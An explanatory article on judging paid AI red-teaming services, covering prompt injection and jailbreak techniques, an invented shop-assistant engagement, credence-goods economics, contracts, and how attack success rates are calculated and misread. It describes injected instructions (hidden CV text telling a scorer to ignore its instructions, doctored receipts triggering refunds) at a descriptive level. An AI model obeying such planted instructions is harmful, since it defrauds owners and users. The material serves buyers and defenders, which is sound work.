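# Judging the quality and coverage of paid AI red-teaming services

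## What an AI red-teaming service does and delivers

AI red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking an AI system to find behaviour its owner does not want. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the idea from its origin in military war games, where a "red team" plays the enemy, through computer security to AI. Some companies attack their own systems, while others pay an outside firm, or vendor, to do it and report what breaks. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) describes a market that runs from consulting engagements to automated testing platforms, in which many buyers cannot tell whether a vendor can test how a real system behaves or only runs a packaged set of prompts.

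A conventional red team tries to get into a system, while an AI red team tries to get a system to act against its own constraints, according to *AI Red Teaming* by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Results also come in degrees, because a language model may refuse a request nine times and grant it on the tenth, or grant half of it, whereas a conventional system either grants access or does not.

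One common attack is the jailbreak, an input that makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. Suppose a bank's chatbot has instructions never to recommend particular shares. It refuses a customer who asks for a recommendation outright, but it may name shares if the customer asks for a short play in which a stockbroker lists his favourites. Role-play like this is a standard technique, as are hypothetical scenarios, encoded text and pressure over many turns.

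In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in material the system reads, and the system follows them against the wishes of its user or owner. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the system to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the system does so. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix, because a language model only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far, without the strict separation between data and commands that a database can enforce.

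Some writers use the term more widely. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* also applies it to instructions that a user types in directly, as when the Stanford student Kevin Liu got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its own instructions. Hidden instructions matter more for an assistant that reads other people's documents, because the attacker needs no access to the assistant.

### The model and the system around it

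A vendor can test a language model alone or a product built on one, but test results for one cannot replace results for the other. The model alone takes in text and produces text. The product adds the owner's instructions, filters, databases, documents and often tools that take actions, such as sending an email or changing a booking.

Microsoft's internal red team had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports from that work that attacks aimed only at a model may not work against the finished product, and that a team that ignores the non-AI parts will likely miss important weaknesses. In one case, a video-processing application had an outdated video component through which a crafted file could reach internal resources. A team that only prompted the model would have had no reason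 to find this weakness.

Tools also increase the damage an injection can do. According to David C, that damage could include anything an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

### One engagement, from scope to retest

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) relies on interviews because industry red teaming is often confidential. For the same reason, the example here is invented. An online shop runs a customer-service assistant that reads customers' messages and uploaded receipts, looks up orders, and can issue refunds of up to £200 without approval. The shop hires a vendor to attack the assistant.

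Work starts with a threat model. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, defines this in an article on red-teaming tools as a description of the system, its relevant vulnerabilities and the contexts in which they might arise, including how people use the system. The threat model sets the scope, meaning which tests are allowed, and defines what counts as harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the damage and working backwards. For the shop, that damage is money paid to someone who is not owed it, or one customer's address shown to another. The vendor then asks who could cause it: a fraudster with a doctored receipt, a customer experimenting in the chat, or an honest customer who confuses the assistant by accident. A superficial vendor can write "jailbreaks and prompt injection" into the scope and leave out the receipts, and the document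 will look complete to a buyer who has not thought of them. Buyers can also influence the scope. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of 17 people in or close to red teaming in China, includes two whose testing scope depended on what the client or their own organisation needed.

The wording of the testers' brief affects the results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 exercises and methods and reports an experiment. The researchers rewrote five real briefs into 45 versions and had the same model attack five target models using each version, for 22,500 attacks in all. Briefs that named the risk very broadly or very precisely did better than those in between. Including examples was associated with more successful attacks, while including an explicit definition of harm was associated with fewer. The attackers were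 software, so human testers might respond differently. Still, a buyer who doesn't see the brief cannot know which harms it steered the testers towards.

Then the shop has to give the red-teamers access. CSET compares this to a bank that hires people to break into its vault. The bank gives them lockpicks and rope if it is worried about burglars, or personnel files if it is worried that someone could trick its staff. Even if the vault withstands the lockpicks, the bank learns little about whether a clerk could be talked into opening it.

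Testers can attack the shop's system through its chat window, but testing how it handles receipts takes more set-up. OWASP's *AI security testing* calls for the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as in production, with attacks sent through the system's own interface so that its filters are tested too. Where necessary, it also calls for a special entry point that sends test documents along the same route as real uploads. Since refunds move money, the shop would also want a copy of the system with dummy customers and a dummy ledger. A vendor in a hurry can skip this set-up by asking only for the chat window or by testing the maker's model on its own, and the report may look just as thorough.

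OWASP's procedure starts with a collection of known attacks and requires testers to tailor them to the system. For systems that retrieve documents, it separates two checks. In the shop example, testers first upload a receipt containing a test instruction and confirm that the text reaches the model, then check whether the model acts on it. If they skip the first check, they can't tell whether a failed attack means the model resisted or the file reader dropped the text. Careful testers also bypass the model and send made-up refund requests straight to the payment software, because a limit that exists only in the assistant's written instructions will not hold against an injection. They test long conversations as well as short ones, because constraints that hold in the first turn may fail by the tenth.

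All this takes time and some imagination, which a vendor can avoid by running a stock library of jailbreaks through the chat window. A log of five thousand stock prompts can even look like more work than a log of forty tailored ones. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* lists stock libraries passed off as original work among the warning signs, according to Help Net Security's summary.

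A person, a fixed rule or another AI model then decides which attempts succeeded. Bullwinkel and colleagues found AI judges good enough for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech, but less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, where the researchers turned to experts. For refunds, the best evidence is the payment ledger, in line with OWASP's advice to check downstream systems for effects instead of scanning the model's text. An assistant can announce a refund it never made, or refuse one after the payment has gone through. A vendor that grades only the transcripts may misjudge both cases, and a buyer who receives only totals will not see the errors.

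The report consists of findings, each a reported weakness with the evidence for it. Microsoft's team records the actor, the steps, the weakness and the impact. One of the shop's findings might be that a customer with a genuine order uploaded a receipt with hidden text, the assistant treated the text as an instruction and refunded goods that nobody returned, and the attack worked in 6 of 20 tries. OWASP asks for the success rate because the same input can produce different results on different runs. It also asks for a list of the threats nobody tested, and treats those gaps in coverage (how much of the relevant territory the test reached) as findings too. This list is the easiest part to omit, because nothing in the report would show that it was missing.

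Repair usually falls to the system's owner. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because attackers can keep rewording them, and prefers hard limits outside the model. For example, the shop might make its payment software reject any refund without a matching return, whatever the assistant requests. When retesting, a good tester does more than upload the original receipt again and close the finding when the attack fails. They also reword the hidden text, move it to another type of file, and check that honest customers still get their refunds. Bullwinkel and colleagues favour several rounds of attack and repair, partly because a repair can introduce new risks.

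### Four forms of service

In an expert engagement, a small team of specialists attacks one system for a fixed period. *Reality Check* (2025) describes these testers as highly skilled in misuse, technical exploits or the subject matter, and assigns them the task of finding deep-seated vulnerabilities. The buyer gets a written report, usually with a modest number of findings and the steps to reproduce them, plus the transcripts if the contract includes them. The term "expert engagement" gives little indication of effort. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks in the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed.

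A scanner is software that sends a library of attacks to a system and scores the replies automatically. It reports pass rates by category, sometimes with full logs, and the buyer can run it again after every change to the product. The problems it can find depend on what its makers had in mind. CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests directly against a target, and placed them between two types. Benchmark-style tools such as NVIDIA's Garak have a fixed set of prompts and a fixed threat model, which for Garak centres on prompt injection. Evaluation harnesses such as Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, provide the software for running tests, but the team has to supply the tests. A benchmark tool with no tests involving receipts will not find the shop's receipt problem however many prompts it sends, but a harness can if someone writes a test for it.

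The same survey found that more than half of the tools used AI judges and that none had built-in support for human scoring. It found no information in their documentation about how reliable the AI scores were. What a buyer can check also depends on the format of the results. With a full log, someone can reread each exchange and disagree with the verdict. A summary percentage doesn't allow this, and it combines attacks that caused a financial loss with attacks that only produced a rude word.

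Crowdsourced programmes open the target to many outside testers, often for prize money, and collect their submissions. *Reality Check* describes members of the public as a complement to experts because they widen the range of risks tested. The submissions vary in quality, and some are duplicates that describe an already reported weakness in different words. The contract determines whether the vendor sorts and checks the submissions or passes them on as they are, which greatly affects what the buyer gets.

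Hybrid services combine people with software, as Microsoft's in-house team does. The team moved from fully manual probing to attacks supported by PyRIT, its open-source framework. PyRIT generates variations on a prompt, runs known attack strategies and scores the replies, while people choose which risks to test and design the attacks on whole systems. A hybrid report contains both findings from manual testing and tables of results from automated runs. Unless the vendor labels which is which, a buyer can mistake ten thousand automated attempts for expert work.

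### Finding a weakness and measuring how often attacks succeed

The shop's doctored receipt proves that a vulnerability exists. One logged case with a matching ledger entry is enough, without statistics. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this use of red teaming a type of "existence proof" and distinguishes it from red teaming as measurement, which has to meet much stricter conditions.

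To measure how often attacks succeed, a vendor must first define success and choose which attack goals to try and what range of goals they represent. An attack goal is the unwanted result the attacker is after, such as a refund on goods never returned. The vendor must also set the number of attempts and the attacker's access and knowledge. Say it writes 200 fraudulent refund requests modelled on those the shop's fraud team sees, tries each once, and finds 8 payments in the ledger. The attack success rate of 4% estimates how often requests of that sort succeed under those conditions, though such rates can be miscalculated. The 6 out of 20 in the earlier finding measures how reliably one attack works, and testers had gone looking for an attack that worked, so it cannot be used to estimate the shop's exposure to ordinary fraud.

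Neither kind of result can replace the other. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that fixed tests make comparison easy but measure harms already defined, while open-ended attack takes far more human effort and can find new ones. Fourteen findings from an expert team can't be read as a rate, because the team could have found fourteen in a sound system or a very bad one, depending on how long it looked. A system can also show a low attack success rate on a fixed set of prompts and still have a serious flaw, such as one that lets an attacker steal money with a doctored receipt.

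## Why buyers cannot see the quality of the work

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Clothes are search goods, because a customer can inspect them before paying. Wine is an experience good, because the customer has to drink it to judge it. The economist Phillip Nelson set out these two categories in 1970, and *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added a third, credence goods. With a credence good, such as a car repair or a medical treatment, the buyer may be unable to judge the quality even after receiving it.

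*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes two senses of the term "credence good". In the first, buyers don't know what they need but can tell whether the result works. A motorist can't say whether the engine needed a new part, but notices if the car still won't start. In the second, buyers know what they want but can't observe what they get or its benefit, as with tuna from dolphin-friendly fishing. A company hiring a red team is like the motorist at first, because it doesn't know how much testing its system needs. Once the work is over, it is more like the tuna buyer, because an assistant with an undiscovered flaw answers customers just as well as one without. Most of the theory on honest selling uses the first sense, so it assumes that buyers can tell when the work has failed, which red-team buyers rarely can.

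### What a clean report is worth

Suppose a system has a serious flaw with probability 0.8. If the flaw exists, a thorough vendor finds it with probability 0.9 and a superficial vendor with probability 0.2. Neither vendor reports flaws that aren't there.

A clean report, meaning one with no serious finding, can arise because the system is sound or because the vendor missed a flaw. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the system has a serious flaw, and that a thorough vendor misses such a flaw 10% of the time and a superficial vendor 80% of the time. The thorough vendor then gives a clean report in 28% of cases, 20% because the system is sound and 8% (0.8 × 0.1) because it missed the flaw. The superficial vendor gives one in 84% of cases, because it misses the flaw in 64% (0.8 × 0.8). After a clean report, the chance that the flaw is still there is 29% (0.08 / 0.28) with the thorough vendor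 and 76% (0.64 / 0.84) with the superficial one. The superficial vendor's report barely changes the buyer's initial estimate of 80%, but it can look the same as the thorough vendor's.

After a clean report, a buyer who initially thought either type of vendor equally likely should put the remaining risk at 64%. The buyer should also lower the chance that the vendor is thorough from a half to a quarter, because superficial vendors produce three times as many clean reports. That second change depends on the high starting risk. If only one system in ten had the flaw, 91% of thorough reports and 98% of superficial ones would be clean, so a single clean report would barely help the buyer tell which type of vendor wrote it.

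Waiting to see whether an attack occurs doesn't help buyers much either. If attackers exploit one in ten remaining flaws within a year, then among clients with clean reports, about 3% of the thorough vendor's and 8% of the superficial vendor's suffer an attack. More than 90% of those superficial vendor's clients therefore have no obvious reason to hire someone else.

Red teaming is only partly a credence good, because a buyer can check a reported flaw by running the attack again but cannot see the flaws the vendor missed. Findings also carry some information about the vendor. In the example, the thorough vendor reports the flaw in 72% of engagements and the superficial one in 16%, so a confirmed finding raises the chance that the vendor is thorough from 50% to 82%.

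But the system in the example has only one flaw. If it had a second that any stock library of jailbreaks would find, both vendors would always report something real. The buyer could confirm the easy flaw and still not know whether anyone had looked properly for the hard one. How well the objection holds therefore depends on what the buyer wanted. A company that wants a list of bugs to fix can judge much of what it paid for, but one that wants to know whether the system is safe to launch is relying on the thoroughness of the search, which it can't check.

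### How poor testing can drive out good

A market in which buyers can't recognise quality may lose its better sellers, even if nobody cheats on a particular job. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explained this with used cars, the bad ones being "lemons". Owners know how good their cars are, but buyers know only the average. In Akerlof's numerical example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so both could gain from any sale.

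At a price of 1, though, only owners of cars with quality up to 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw, the average falls to 0.375, and the cars are worth 0.56 to a buyer. At every price, the cars for sale are worth less to buyers than the price, so nobody trades.

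The same could happen in red teaming. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a thorough engagement costs a vendor £60,000 to deliver and is worth £90,000 to the buyer, while a superficial one costs £10,000 and is worth £15,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart, and who expect half of vendors to be thorough, will pay at most £52,500. Thorough vendors can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave the market or do less work. Buyers who realise this will pay no more than £15,000. Akerlof counts the loss of legitimate business as a cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated buyers lose.

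The quality of Akerlof's cars is fixed, whereas a vendor decides how hard to work on each job. But he also points out that when buyers judge by a market average, sellers as a group get most of the reward for good quality. A vendor that spends an extra week on a client's system bears the whole cost of that week, and a client who can't see the difference won't pay more for that work than for a rival's.

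### When honest service survives

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways sellers of credence goods can cheat. Undertreatment means supplying too little to solve the problem. A vendor undertreats the online shop when it sends stock jailbreaks through the chat window and never tries a doctored receipt. Overtreatment means supplying more than the problem justifies, such as three weeks of expert attacks on a chatbot that only gives out opening hours. Overcharging means billing for something the seller didn't supply, such as ten days of expert work when the vendor only ran a scanner overnight.

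Customers in other markets have reason to worry that sellers treat less informed buyers differently. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

Still, the two economists show that prices alone can keep sellers honest if three conditions hold. Customers must be alike in their risks and in what they would gain from a solution. They must also stay with the seller who diagnoses the problem. Finally, the market needs either liability or verifiability. Liability means a seller can't give the cheap service to a customer who needs the expensive one. Verifiability means customers can observe and prove which service they received, even if they don't know whether they needed it.

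Verifiability leads to honest advice through the vendor's prices. A vendor that charges £15,000 for the superficial engagement and £65,000 for the thorough one makes £5,000 on either at the costs given earlier, so it gains nothing by recommending the wrong one. If it cut the price of the thorough engagement to £62,000, it would make more on the superficial one and would have a reason to recommend that to everybody. Buyers who know the vendor's costs can work this out, and in the model they pay enough for honest advice that the seller profits most by setting equal margins. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call buyers' knowledge of costs "obviously a very strong assumption".

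Under liability alone, sellers charge one fixed price and supply the cheapest service that solves the problem, because extra work would raise their costs but not their income. With neither protection, they always supply the cheap service and charge for the expensive one. Customers expect this, so the market collapses unless the cheap service is worth buying at the expensive one's price.

Red-teaming customers differ from one another. *Too Much or Too Little?* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Konovalov, 2023) finds that sellers who can charge different customers different prices do so by varying the amount of advice they give. Where customers differ mainly in the expected cost of serving them properly, some get more than they need. The condition that customers stay with one seller is more realistic, because a second vendor would need its own access, threat model and tailored attacks, so a second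 opinion can cost nearly as much as the first.

The model fits red teaming worst in its treatment of diagnosis. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that the expert learns what the customer needs, and they set aside hidden differences in diagnostic effort and ability. In red teaming, diagnosis is most of the service. A vendor that never tests the receipts fails to find the flaw rather than concealing it. Equal margins might lead the vendor to recommend the right engagement, but they won't make its testers work hard in the second week.

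### Testing the remedies in a laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues tested these protections on 936 students. Each group of eight had four sellers and four customers, who kept their roles for 16 rounds. In each round, a customer had an even chance of needing an expensive service, which cost the seller 6 points to supply, or a cheap one, which cost 2. Sellers posted a price between 1 and 11 points for each service. A customer who bought paid the price and received 10 points if the service was sufficient, or nothing if it wasn't. Anyone who didn't trade got 1.6 points. Only the seller learned which service the customer needed before deciding what to supply and what to charge.

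The researchers switched liability, verifiability, reputation and competition on or off in all 16 combinations. Reputation meant that customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, but couldn't see how other customers had fared. Competition meant that customers could choose among four sellers after seeing their prices, instead of being matched with one at random. The table shows eight of the combinations. Its last column gives the share of the possible gains from trade that customers and sellers together achieved, counting only gains above the 1.6 points for staying out.

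| Features switched on | Customers who bought | Undertreatment, when the buyer needed the expensive service | Possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Liability | 82% | impossible | 84% |
| Liability and verifiability | 82% | impossible | 81% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Competition and reputation | 85% | 64% | 14% |
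| Verifiability, competition and reputation | 93% | 36% | 46% |

Verifiability made no significant difference on its own, although in theory it should have worked as well as liability. About 95% of the price lists in that condition gave sellers a larger profit on the cheap service, so they could still gain by supplying too little, even with proof of what they had supplied. Equal margins were rare and didn't produce the predicted honesty either. Sellers who earned the same profit on both services gave the expensive one to 40% of the customers who needed only the cheap one.

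When buyers had no other protection, competition cut the average price from 7.1 points to 5.4 but did not reduce undertreatment. Reputation alone brought in more customers, but sellers undertreated them about as often as before. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that customers may have become too trusting. They note that reputation had large effects in Huck, Lünser and Tyran's experiments on experience goods, possibly because buyers in those experiments always detected cheating.

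Two results are more encouraging for a buyer who can't get liability. Verifiability, competition and reputation together did better than any other combination without liability. Even with no protection, 27% of sellers supplied the appropriate service in every round.

Students trading points differ greatly from security firms, and the experiment's software enforced liability perfectly by making undertreatment impossible. Customers also saw their earnings after each round. They bought in 57% of the rounds that followed a sufficient service, but only 32% of those that followed undertreatment. A company with a clean red-team report usually gets no such feedback, so reputation might work even less well than it did in the laboratory.

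### What a contract can supply

A contract can make much of the work verifiable. The online shop can require complete logs, the hours each tester worked, labels separating manual from automated attacks, and a list of the threats nobody tested. These terms make overcharging harder, but they help less with undertreatment, partly because the buyer has to understand the evidence. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that asking a mechanic for the replaced parts is of little use to a customer who can't tell an oil filter from an air filter. A shop manager may be just as unable to interpret a log of five thousand prompts.

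Liability had the largest effect in the experiment, but it is much harder to write into a contract. If a fraudster steals refunds with a doctored receipt six months after a clean report, the vendor may not be at fault. The shop may have changed its model or file reader since the test, or the fraudster may have used a technique that nobody knew at the time. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* describes the same difficulty in dentistry, where a wisdom tooth may hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up. Dulleck and Kerschbamer add that longer liability periods for repairs leave more time for unrelated failures, and that an owner who is fully compensated has less reason to take care. A shop with a vendor's guarantee might likewise put off building limits into its payment software.

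If the shop keeps a copy of the tested system, it can try the fraudster's attack on that copy. If the attack works, the flaw was there during the test. Under the probabilities in the earlier example, and assuming the vendor was equally likely to be superficial or thorough beforehand, the vendor is then eight times as likely to have been superficial as thorough. The shop would still need to show that receipts were in scope and that the technique was known. It couldn't prove poor work from the miss alone, because the thorough vendor misses one flaw in ten. If the shop rents its model from another company, it may not be able to keep the old version.

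A buyer can enforce a promise about the work more easily than a promise about the result. If the contract requires tests with hidden text in every type of file the buyer's AI assistant accepts, and the logs contain none for PDFs, the buyer can refuse payment without waiting for a real attack to succeed. A vendor can still meet this requirement with a few careless attempts, so it protects the buyer more against missing work than against poor work.

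Penalties for missed flaws also have to be very large, because so few missed flaws are exposed. For the invented vendors, thorough work costs £50,000 more than superficial work and leaves a missed flaw in 8% of engagements rather than 64%. If one missed flaw in ten is later exposed and traced to the vendor, a penalty of £900,000 costs the superficial vendor an average of £57,600 per engagement and the thorough one £7,200. The difference of £50,400 barely exceeds the extra cost of thorough work. Few vendors would accept such a penalty on an engagement worth £90,000 to the buyer, and a small firm might be unable to pay it.

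Paying for findings avoids that problem, since a vendor that finds a flaw has an incentive to report it. A bonus of £90,000 for the same flaw would earn the thorough vendor £64,800 on average and the superficial one £14,400, again a difference of £50,400. The bonus can be a tenth of the penalty because the buyer sees every reported flaw but only one in ten of the missed ones. A flat fee pays the same for thorough and superficial work, and a day rate pays more for longer engagements even if the vendor uses the time poorly.

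Bonuses lead to disputes because a vendor can exaggerate how serious a flaw is or split one weakness into several findings, and a buyer can avoid paying by denying that a finding is serious. The contract needs to define a serious flaw and name someone neutral to apply the definition. The buyer could also hire one firm to write the threat model and recommend the amount of testing, and another to do the testing, so that the first gains nothing from recommending too much or too little. Some countries similarly separate diagnosis from sale by barring doctors from selling the drugs they prescribe.

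Buyers who rely on competition and reputation need to compare vendors on more than price and how reassuring their reports are. Clients who prefer reassuring reports will favour the superficial vendor, whose reports are clean three times as often as the thorough vendor's. Buyers might compare vendors better by using signals of skill that weak vendors can't easily copy, accreditation, or tests with planted flaws.

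Bonuses also give vendors less incentive when flaws are rare. If only one system in ten has the serious flaw, a thorough vendor earns an average of £8,100 from the £90,000 bonus for £60,000 of work. When a system is probably sound, the buyer therefore has to pay mainly for the search itself, which it can't judge from the findings.

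## Attack success rates: what the number counts

Vendors often summarize an engagement as one percentage, the attack success rate (ASR). Testers can calculate several different percentages from the same attacks, so a reported ASR of 4% may be neither the chance that an attacker gets in nor a grade for the system or the vendor.

### From a log of attempts to a percentage

Besides the goals, the definition of success and the number of attempts, a tester who wants a rate has to settle on an attack method, the system's settings and a rule for combining the attempts. A judge then marks each attempt as a success or a failure. If there are n goals and the tester makes K attempts at each, two possible rules are:

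- attempt-level ASR = successful attempts ÷ (n × K)
- goal-level ASR = goals with at least one successful attempt ÷ n

Say the online shop's vendor picks ten kinds of refund fraud and tries each one 20 times. One kind works 18 times, another works 10 times, a third works twice and the other seven never work. The vendor could correctly report an attempt-level rate of 15% (30 of 200 attempts) or a goal-level rate of 30% (3 of 10 kinds). If only one kind worked on its first try, the vendor could also correctly report a first-attempt rate of 10%.

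The most useful figure depends on which attackers the buyer expects. In a comparison of system cards, the documents where AI companies report tests of their models, VentureBeat contrasts a phishing campaign that reaches millions of users once each with a state-backed attacker who runs thousands of variations against one target. The attempt-level rate suits the phishing campaign, and the goal-level rate suits the state-backed attacker.

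Testers can also combine results across attacks. Suppose the vendor has five ways of hiding text in a receipt, and each works for a different two of the ten goals. The success rate is 100% if a goal counts as achieved when any of the five works, but 20% for the best single one. Chouldechova and colleagues found researchers using the same label, "Top-1", for both calculations. They also distinguish attacks tuned on the goals used for scoring from attacks tried on new goals. Tuned attacks will usually have higher success rates than they would on new goals.

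### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate, much as a poll estimates how a country will vote. The ten kinds of refund fraud are a sample of all the frauds that matter to the buyer. The threat model has to describe that larger group by stating what counts as success, which goals attackers might have and how common each is, and what attackers can know and do.

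A comparison of rates is meaningful when it meets two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the quantities behind the rates are worth comparing at all. The researchers' example is a medical trial that compares survival after two years on a new drug with survival after three years on the old one. Adding patients would make both figures more precise, but it wouldn't make the comparison fair.

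The other condition, measurement validity, requires each rate to accurately estimate the quantity it is meant to estimate. Two vendors might both define their rate as the share of serious fraud goals that succeed within 20 attempts, which makes the rates coherent. But if one of them fills its list with requests that any honest customer could make, its rate isn't a valid measure of fraud. An unreliable judge also makes a rate less valid.

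### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a goal has the same chance p of succeeding, and the result of one attempt doesn't affect the next. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. In 392 attempts, that chance rises to about 98%, because the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^392, or about 2%.

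The number 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues critiqued. Huang and colleagues tested two ways of jailbreaking a version of Meta's language model Llama 2. The existing method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, adds a string of characters to a request and refines that string over 500 steps. Huang and colleagues' own method, Generation Exploitation, varies the settings that control how the model selects words. They reported success rates of 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient and 0.89 for Generation Exploitation, and concluded that their method was more effective.

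But they had counted the successes differently. For each request, Greedy Coordinate Gradient got one reply, using the final version of its string. Generation Exploitation got 392 replies, eight at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model chose the most promising one for the judge. The 0.89 is therefore close to the share of requests for which at least one of 392 replies was harmful. Generation Exploitation may still be the better method, but we can't tell from these two numbers. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison in which Greedy Coordinate Gradient also gets 392 tries, using strings from its intermediate steps.

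They then ran their own experiment on two sizes of Llama 2 with 100 harmful requests, collecting 49 replies to each request at each of the 49 settings. The success rate for a single reply stayed at about 20% under nearly all the settings. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 replies rose with temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks words.

An average success rate of 20% can result from very different patterns. If one request in five always works and the rest never do, the share of requests that have succeeded at least once is 20% after one attempt and still 20% after 49. If every request works a fifth of the time, nearly all of them will succeed at least once in 49 attempts. Raising the temperature moved the results towards the second pattern. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a given try, but more requests had some chance of succeeding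 instead of practically none.

Repeated attempts can also make an elaborate attack look more effective than it is. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models and counted a method as successful if any of roughly 50 attempts worked, but they tried each undisguised request only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 undisguised requests to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original study reached 88% on that model, and many of the others were below 60%.

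The 83% and 88% came from different judges, so the five-point gap isn't reliable. The high temperature also matters, because a customer using the shop's chat window can't change that setting. Even so, a buyer should ask how often plain requests succeed with the same number of attempts. If a vendor's attacks reach 85% and repeated plain requests reach 80%, the vendor's skill has added little to the rate.

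### What Claude Opus 4.5's figures imply

Anthropic published attack success rates for repeated attempts in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5. The security firm Gray Swan had tested the model with attacks chosen from a public competition because they worked against several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals but still falls* reports success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred.

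If every goal had a 4.7% chance of success per attempt, the formula would give about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The reported figures are lower, and much lower at a hundred attempts. The most likely explanation is that some goals are much harder than others. Attacks on easy goals succeed within the first few attempts, and further attempts at hard ones mostly fail.

The table compares the reported rates with three invented sets of goals.

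| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported for Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | not reported |
| Every goal has a 4.7% chance per attempt | 4.7% | 38% | 99% | 100% |
| 63% of goals have a 7.5% chance, the rest have none | 4.7% | 34% | 63% | 63% |
| 61% of goals have a 7.7% chance, the rest have 0.05% | 4.7% | 34% | 63% | 76% |

The last two rows both fit the published figures closely. In one, more than a third of the goals stay safe however many times an attacker tries, while in the other, enough attempts eventually reach some of those goals too. It's impossible to tell from the three published rates which is closer to the truth, so a buyer shouldn't extend the curve beyond the number of attempts the vendor made.

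The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts, and one who sends near-copies of the same failed attack will do worse.

Attack success rates are also easily attributed to the wrong kind of test. VentureBeat presents 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% as coding results, but they come from Gray Swan's benchmark, which covered tool use more generally. Anthropic reports a separate coding test, in which the rate was 0.3% after one attempt and 10.0% after 200 when the model reasoned at length before answering. A company using VentureBeat's figures to choose a coding assistant would have thought the model far easier to attack than it was in the coding test.

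### The choice of goals

A tester can raise an attack success rate by including requests that aren't harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate large AI companies' usage policies, with ten in each of 16 categories. In some categories, such as adult content, models answered 80% to 94% of the plain requests on the first try. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the requests wouldn't violate the policies under any reasonable reading. For example, one asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work.

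The political category led to a more serious mistake. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models, despite OpenAI's ban on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests with the policy and judged that answering would clearly break it for only one, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A high success rate on those requests is therefore weak evidence of whether the models obeyed the policy.

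Comparing categories is also risky when nobody has matched the difficulty of their tests. Suppose the shop's vendor reports attack success rates of 40% for rude replies and 4% for refund fraud. The assistant may be worse at staying polite than at protecting money, or the vendor may have written harder tests for rudeness than for fraud. Chouldechova and colleagues accept the comparison if both sets of requests match what real users send, since the rates then show how often each problem would occur in practice.

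The choice of attacks can also bias a comparison between models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) explains that models targeted in Gray Swan's competitions tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark, because people tailored many of the attacks to them. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that weren't targets. This makes the comparison fairer, but it means nobody wrote these attacks specifically to beat the models in the chart.

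### Several rates for one model

The same card contains very different attack success rates for Claude Fable 5.1. Some come from a newer Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 existing prompt injection attacks in 37 scenarios, each of which serves as an attack goal. Others come from Shade, a Gray Swan attack tool that adapts to its target.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, all scenarios | Success on one attempt | 0.1% |
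| Benchmark, all scenarios | Success within 15 attempts | 1.0% |
| Benchmark, coding only | Success within 15 attempts | 0.3% |
| Benchmark, operating a computer through its screen | Success within 15 attempts | 4.1% |
| Shade, coding | Successful attempts | 9.26% |
| Shade, coding | Scenarios breached within 200 attempts | 31 of 40 (78%) |
| Shade, coding, with injection detectors on | Successful attempts | 2.05% |
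| Shade, coding, with injection detectors on | Scenarios breached within 200 attempts | 18 of 40 (45%) |

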